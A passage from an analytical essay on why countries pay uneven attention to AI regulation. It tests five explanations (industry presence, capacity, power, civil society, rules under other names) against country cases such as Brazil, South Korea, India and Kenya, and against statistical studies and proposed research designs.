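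But by then Motaung's case had taken 28 months, much of it spent on whether the court could hear it. American moderators fared better, although they didn't have an AI statute either. One of them sued Facebook in September 2018, and in May 2020 the company agreed to pay $52 million to 11,250 current and former moderators in four states, without admitting wrongdoing. That is about $4,600 each before legal fees, which isn't much for a lasting illness, but the settlement came without a long dispute over jurisdiction.

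A Kenyan AI law could still help if it made companies responsible for conditions at their contractors, so the next group of workers wouldn't have to spend two years on that question. Parliament could do the same with a short amendment to employment law, which would also cover call centres and clothing factories. Meanwhile, labour inspectors could check whether outsourcing companies provide proper counselling and whether they limit the time workers spend on violent material.

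## Which explanation fits which countries

India gives platforms less time to remove a sexual deepfake than the United States does, and Austria sets no fixed deadline. This order does not follow from the three countries' wealth or the size of their AI industries. Comparisons like this can test the five explanations for uneven attention if each explanation yields a prediction that could be wrong.

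### A prediction from each view

| View | Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies and large markets | Rules are most common where developers are based or earn the most | The EU and California have frontier AI laws | Congress has passed no frontier law; India relied on guidelines |
| Development and capacity | Rules are most common where governments are rich and regulators are skilled | Norway leads GIRAI; South Korea has 17 AI laws | Peru has a general AI law; Canada and Britain do not |
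| Powerful states and companies | Rules are most common where governments sit in the main forums and depend little on American trade | France and Italy belong to the main forums and have binding rules | India hosted a summit without passing a general law |
| Civil society, press and public concern | Rules come sooner where campaigners are strong and the press reports harm | Campaigns influenced laws or bills in Mexico and Brazil | China has binding rules without a free press |
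| Other names | Regional gaps shrink when researchers count rules by the harm they address | African countries have many data laws | Frontier AI laws remain concentrated in a few places |

Some of these predictions are ambiguous. Canada has endorsed every major international initiative, but it also sells most of its exports to the United States. The view that powerful states set the agenda could therefore explain either a Canadian AI law or the lack of one. The most informative countries are those where two views clearly predict different outcomes.

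### Brazil, Chile and other countries without frontier developers

Brazil and Chile outrank the United States on GIRAI, although neither has a frontier developer. Other places without one also pay attention to models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 places that host no frontier developer, including Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the EU. It reviews their laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting harmful uses, and reporting serious incidents.

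Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three areas, so a government can take an interest in these models without having a domestic developer. But only 22% of the provisions were binding. Only the EU and South Korea had economy-wide duties in force for developers to assess systemic risk, and only the EU required them to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of AI nearly four times as often as system capabilities.

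This roughly fits the argument from leverage, if that argument is limited to binding rules on developers. Governments regulate the courts, banks and platforms they can reach, and mostly write guidance about the companies they can't. The support is weaker than it looks, because Schwab and colleagues chose the 20 places for variety and based their four areas partly on the EU's own law, which made the EU likely to do well.

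Brazil's binding provisions on generative AI come from bodies that existed long before the technology. A 2025 resolution by the National Council of Justice covers how courts use AI, and a 2026 resolution by the electoral court covers people who distribute synthetic campaign material. Neither regulates model developers. About four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues found to be governing generative AI also existed long before it.

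The campaign by Coalizão Direitos na Rede helps explain why Brazil has a rights-based bill. Chile fits the view about international forums better, since it belongs to the OECD, hosted the Santiago meeting and signed the Bletchley Declaration. But membership can't explain why Chile's government now wants a much looser law. The governing party changed when President Kast took office, while Chile's income, market and seats in forums hardly did. None of the five views treats the governing party as a main cause.

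### The United States and South Korea

The view that debate follows AI companies fits the United States least well. The country has most of the leading developers and has passed 25 AI-related laws, but none of those laws is a general federal statute on AI or on frontier risk.

One reply is that a company's presence also gives it power over the government. *AI regulation*, a theoretical study, models the relationship as a game in which a government introduces a rule and a company can comply, evade it or leave. If the company evades it, the government can tolerate this or try to regulate across borders. In a later version, companies share their profits with places that regulate lightly, and governments compete to get ahead of one another.

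This plausibly explains why Congress has moved slowly, but it makes the original prediction much weaker. If having developers at home can lead to either more rules or fewer, both California and Congress fit, and something else must explain why they differ. Leverage is probably a better explanation of which governments can regulate developers than of which ones choose to.

Almost every explanation seems to fit South Korea. By Stanford HAI's count, it has passed more AI laws than any G20 country except the United States. It is rich, has capable regulators, hosted the Seoul summit and belongs to the network of safety institutes. Its journalists exposed the Telegram deepfake channels. Because so many of the proposed causes are present, South Korea helps very little in choosing between them.

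South Korea's frontier AI law counts somewhat against the strictest version of the leverage argument because, on the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no South Korean company had trained a model above California's frontier threshold by the end of July 2026. The government may have set a low cap on the law's fines to protect local companies, to avoid a dispute with Washington, or both.

### India's change of mind

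India has a large market, a seat in the G20 and its own AI Safety Institute, but still chose voluntary guidelines in November 2025. That choice fits the view that governments put development first. Seven months later, however, its technology minister said India needed a new AI law.

Comparing a country with its recent past is useful because much about the country stays the same. India's income, market and regulatory staff hardly changed in those seven months, so these factors may explain why it started with guidelines but not why ministers changed their minds.

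Countries in the Global South account for 203 of the 306 new cases in which a national framework covers a GIRAI topic, according to the Global Center on AI Governance. Income changes too slowly to explain this growth. Policies spreading from abroad, or the sudden popularity of chatbots, are more likely causes.

### Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa

Whether Nigeria or Kenya looks more active on AI policy depends on the measure. Nigeria leads Africa on GIRAI, while a Kenyan Senate committee has advised against Kenya's AI bill. But in July, Schwab and colleagues found provisions in all four of their areas in Kenya, though none was binding. In Nigeria, they found only proposals, covering two areas. Neither country has a general AI law in force.

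GIRAI covers much more than rules on general-purpose models, so Nigeria might rank ahead of Kenya only because of how the index was built.

South Africa is harder to explain by capacity or markets. Both views would put it ahead of Kenya, because its data protection act has been in full force since 2021 and it attracts more investment in AI applications than its neighbours. But Schwab and colleagues found no provisions there in any of their four areas, and the government withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. The view about international forums fits the two countries better, because Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes and South Africa doesn't.

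Kenya also had the lowest score of the 20 places on a composite of economic weight, defence, computing, diplomacy, democracy and participation in AI forums, with 3.42 compared with France's 8.15. Switzerland, which is far richer than Kenya, had provisions in only one area. Wealth and power are therefore poor predictors of how many areas a country's written commitments cover, though Kenya's lack of binding rules fits the capacity view.

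South Africa's result also illustrates the argument that countries may address AI under other names, because a search for rules on general-purpose AI does not count the country's data protection act.

### What statistical studies find

Showing how common a pattern is takes data from many countries. Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) compared 734 AI policy initiatives from 78 countries and regional organisations with several national indicators. High-income countries produced 74% of the initiatives but have only about a sixth of the world's population. The report gives two figures for the share produced by the 15 countries best prepared for AI, according to an International Monetary Fund index: 46% in one passage and 53% in another.

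These comparisons take one indicator at a time, so they can't show whether income still matters after accounting for the strength of regulators, for example. They also leave out trade ties and earlier data protection laws. The link with AI preparedness is partly built in, because the IMF's index counts legal frameworks toward a country's score.

The count of initiatives also has problems. It includes voluntary principles from companies, which helps the United States reach 131, and only 12 of the 734 entries are laws. The breakdown by income must also contain an error below the top row, because it gives upper-middle-income countries a total of three initiatives, while China, one of those countries, has 27.

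Internet use only weakly predicted the number of initiatives in the same data. India had 25 initiatives with 46% of its people online, while Iceland and Qatar had few, although everybody there was online. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the figures are not adjusted for population, and Iceland has far fewer people than India.

Evidence on democracy is inconclusive. *Exploring National Artificial Intelligence Policy Trajectories Through Democracy* (McIlvaney, 2025), an undergraduate thesis, compared electoral democracy scores with the number of AI policies in 69 countries and found no statistically significant relationship. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The policies counted also included funding programmes, which a government can announce without pressure from voters.

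Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used nationally representative surveys from 47 countries and found that democracy partly explains why people in emerging economies accept AI more readily. This complicates the public-concern explanation, because an undemocratic country may have few AI rules either because its people aren't worried or because its government doesn't have to listen to them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) relates support for regulation to trust in government and perceived risk in seven countries, including Brazil, India and South Africa. It can help explain which people want regulation, but seven countries are too few to show whether governments respond to that demand.

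The closest statistical support for the argument about other names comes from laws on online misinformation. *Lawful but Awful* (2025) found that internet use and income had little to do with when countries first passed such laws. Poorer countries tended to pass them slightly earlier, but the relationship was weak. So at least one kind of digital regulation doesn't follow the usual pattern of rich countries acting first. But the comparison doesn't measure how well the laws protect people, and governments can use them against critics.

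Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, compared eight countries to explain why some centralised control over AI in national government while others shared it with local governments and companies. They looked at combinations of income, research capacity and ethical risk. Among rich countries, those with strong research tended to share control, while those with weaker research tended to centralise it.

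The study compares eight countries on three causes that can each be high or low. That gives eight possible combinations, an average of one country for each, so a single unusual government could change the result. All eight countries had also begun to govern AI, so the study can't explain why others hadn't. Its measure of shared control includes the number of open AI models and datasets, which a country with strong research is likely to have anyway.

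Income is only part of the explanation. The World Bank's *AI readiness is a policy choice* identifies 24 countries that are better prepared for AI than expected. Rwanda, which has a Responsible AI Office and a modern privacy law, is the only low-income country among them. Its example shows that poor governments can do a good deal to prepare for AI, although they rarely do.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

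Rich countries tend to have most of the other things that might encourage debate about AI. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (2025) found that access to electricity, internet use, digital skills and AI use all rise closely with income per person. A finding that digital skills or internet use predicts AI policy may therefore reflect little more than income.

A factor can appear to have a large effect until other factors are included in the analysis. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) tested whether the exposure of a country's jobs to AI predicts how many people there use it. In data from Microsoft, the estimated effect was about 204 when exposure was the only factor. Adding income and the share of white-collar jobs reduced the estimate to −12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study is about AI use, but research on AI laws faces the same difficulty.

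Adding countries does less to separate the effects of income and regulatory capacity when the two are closely correlated. If their correlation were 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always rise together, the variance of the estimate of either effect would be 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A study of all 135 countries in GIRAI would then separate the two effects about as well as a study of 26 countries in which income and regulatory capacity were uncorrelated.

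Frontier AI laws provide almost no data for testing the five explanations. Only the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have such laws, and three of these five cases are in the United States.

Countries also copy one another, so they are not independent tests. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If ten neighbouring societies share a custom because one invented it, they are closer to one piece of evidence than ten. National AI strategies are a clear example. Of the 74 in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), 71 support national research and 68 endorse ethical AI, but fewer than 30 focus on legislation. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* describes an analysis of 56 strategies that grouped the American one with those of Brazil, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. When the texts are this similar, it is hard to learn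 from them why each government wrote one.

The choice of cases can obscure which explanation fits a country as much as copying does. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions and acknowledges that they are not a representative sample. None is in Africa or Latin America, where several of the explanations most need testing.

Cause and effect may also run in both directions. A strong campaign can lead to a bill, but a bill also gives campaigners something to organise around. A government may write rules because it joined an international forum, or be invited to join one because it was already writing rules.

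### Where the views compete

Several of the five views describe different stages of one process, so they can all be right about the same country. Reporters and campaigners affect whether officials notice a harm. International forums affect which policy responses officials can draw on when they do. Ministers' priorities affect whether a bill gets time, and drafting and enforcing it takes skilled staff. The country's leverage then limits which companies the law can bind.

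*Discursive framing and organizational venues*, a comparison of Nordic countries, supports this reading. It found that EU ideas about AI had entered public documents across the region, but that governments took them up to different degrees, partly because their organisational capacity differed. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, similarly concludes that the AI Act's influence abroad looks less like a Brussels effect than like experimentalist governance, in which governments try different rules and revise them based on each other's experience.

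The explanations are still disputed. A government without an AI law may be unable to write one or may not want one, and the two cases call for quite different remedies. Hosting AI companies may make a country more or less likely to regulate. A country may stay quiet in the debate because others exclude it, or it may complain of exclusion while avoiding rules it could pass at home.

The explanation that some regions address AI safety under other names competes with all the others, because if it is right, part of the gap between regions does not exist. If counting every rule by the harm it addresses removed most of the gap on fraud or abuse, there would be much less for income, leverage or advocacy to explain. The short list of frontier AI laws would still need an explanation.

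### Data that could separate them

The most useful evidence would come from tracking the same countries every year and recording the date of each stage: the first press reports of a harm, the first question in parliament, the draft, the vote and the first penalty. It would group rules by the harm they address, including rules in fraud and employment law. Lack of capacity would be a likely reason if proposals usually failed before anyone drafted them, but not if finished drafts waited years for a vote.

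Schwab and colleagues have made a start by distinguishing countries confirmed to have no rule from those nobody checked. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) scores 24 countries on 22 indicators of readiness for frontier risks and is due to become an annual series. It found that most had suitable institutions, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If more of these countries gain such arrangements over the next few years, researchers could check whether money, staff, a new data centre or a serious incident came first.

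Sudden changes that begin outside a country would be even more informative. When the American aid agency USAID closed in 2025, groups that had relied on it lost money for reasons unrelated to AI debate in their own countries. If campaigning drives debate, attention should have fallen most where those groups lost the most money. But some ministries lost aid at the same time, so researchers would have to separate the effect of campaigners' losses from the effect of regulators' losses.

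A donor could test the capacity view more directly. Suppose 40 governments asked for help writing AI rules and the donor had enough legal drafters for 20. It could choose the 20 by lottery, which would make the two groups similar on average in income, trade and politics. If the governments with drafters introduced many more bills over the next three years, a shortage of staff had been holding them back. If both groups introduced about the same number, the main obstacle was probably something else, most likely what ministers wanted.
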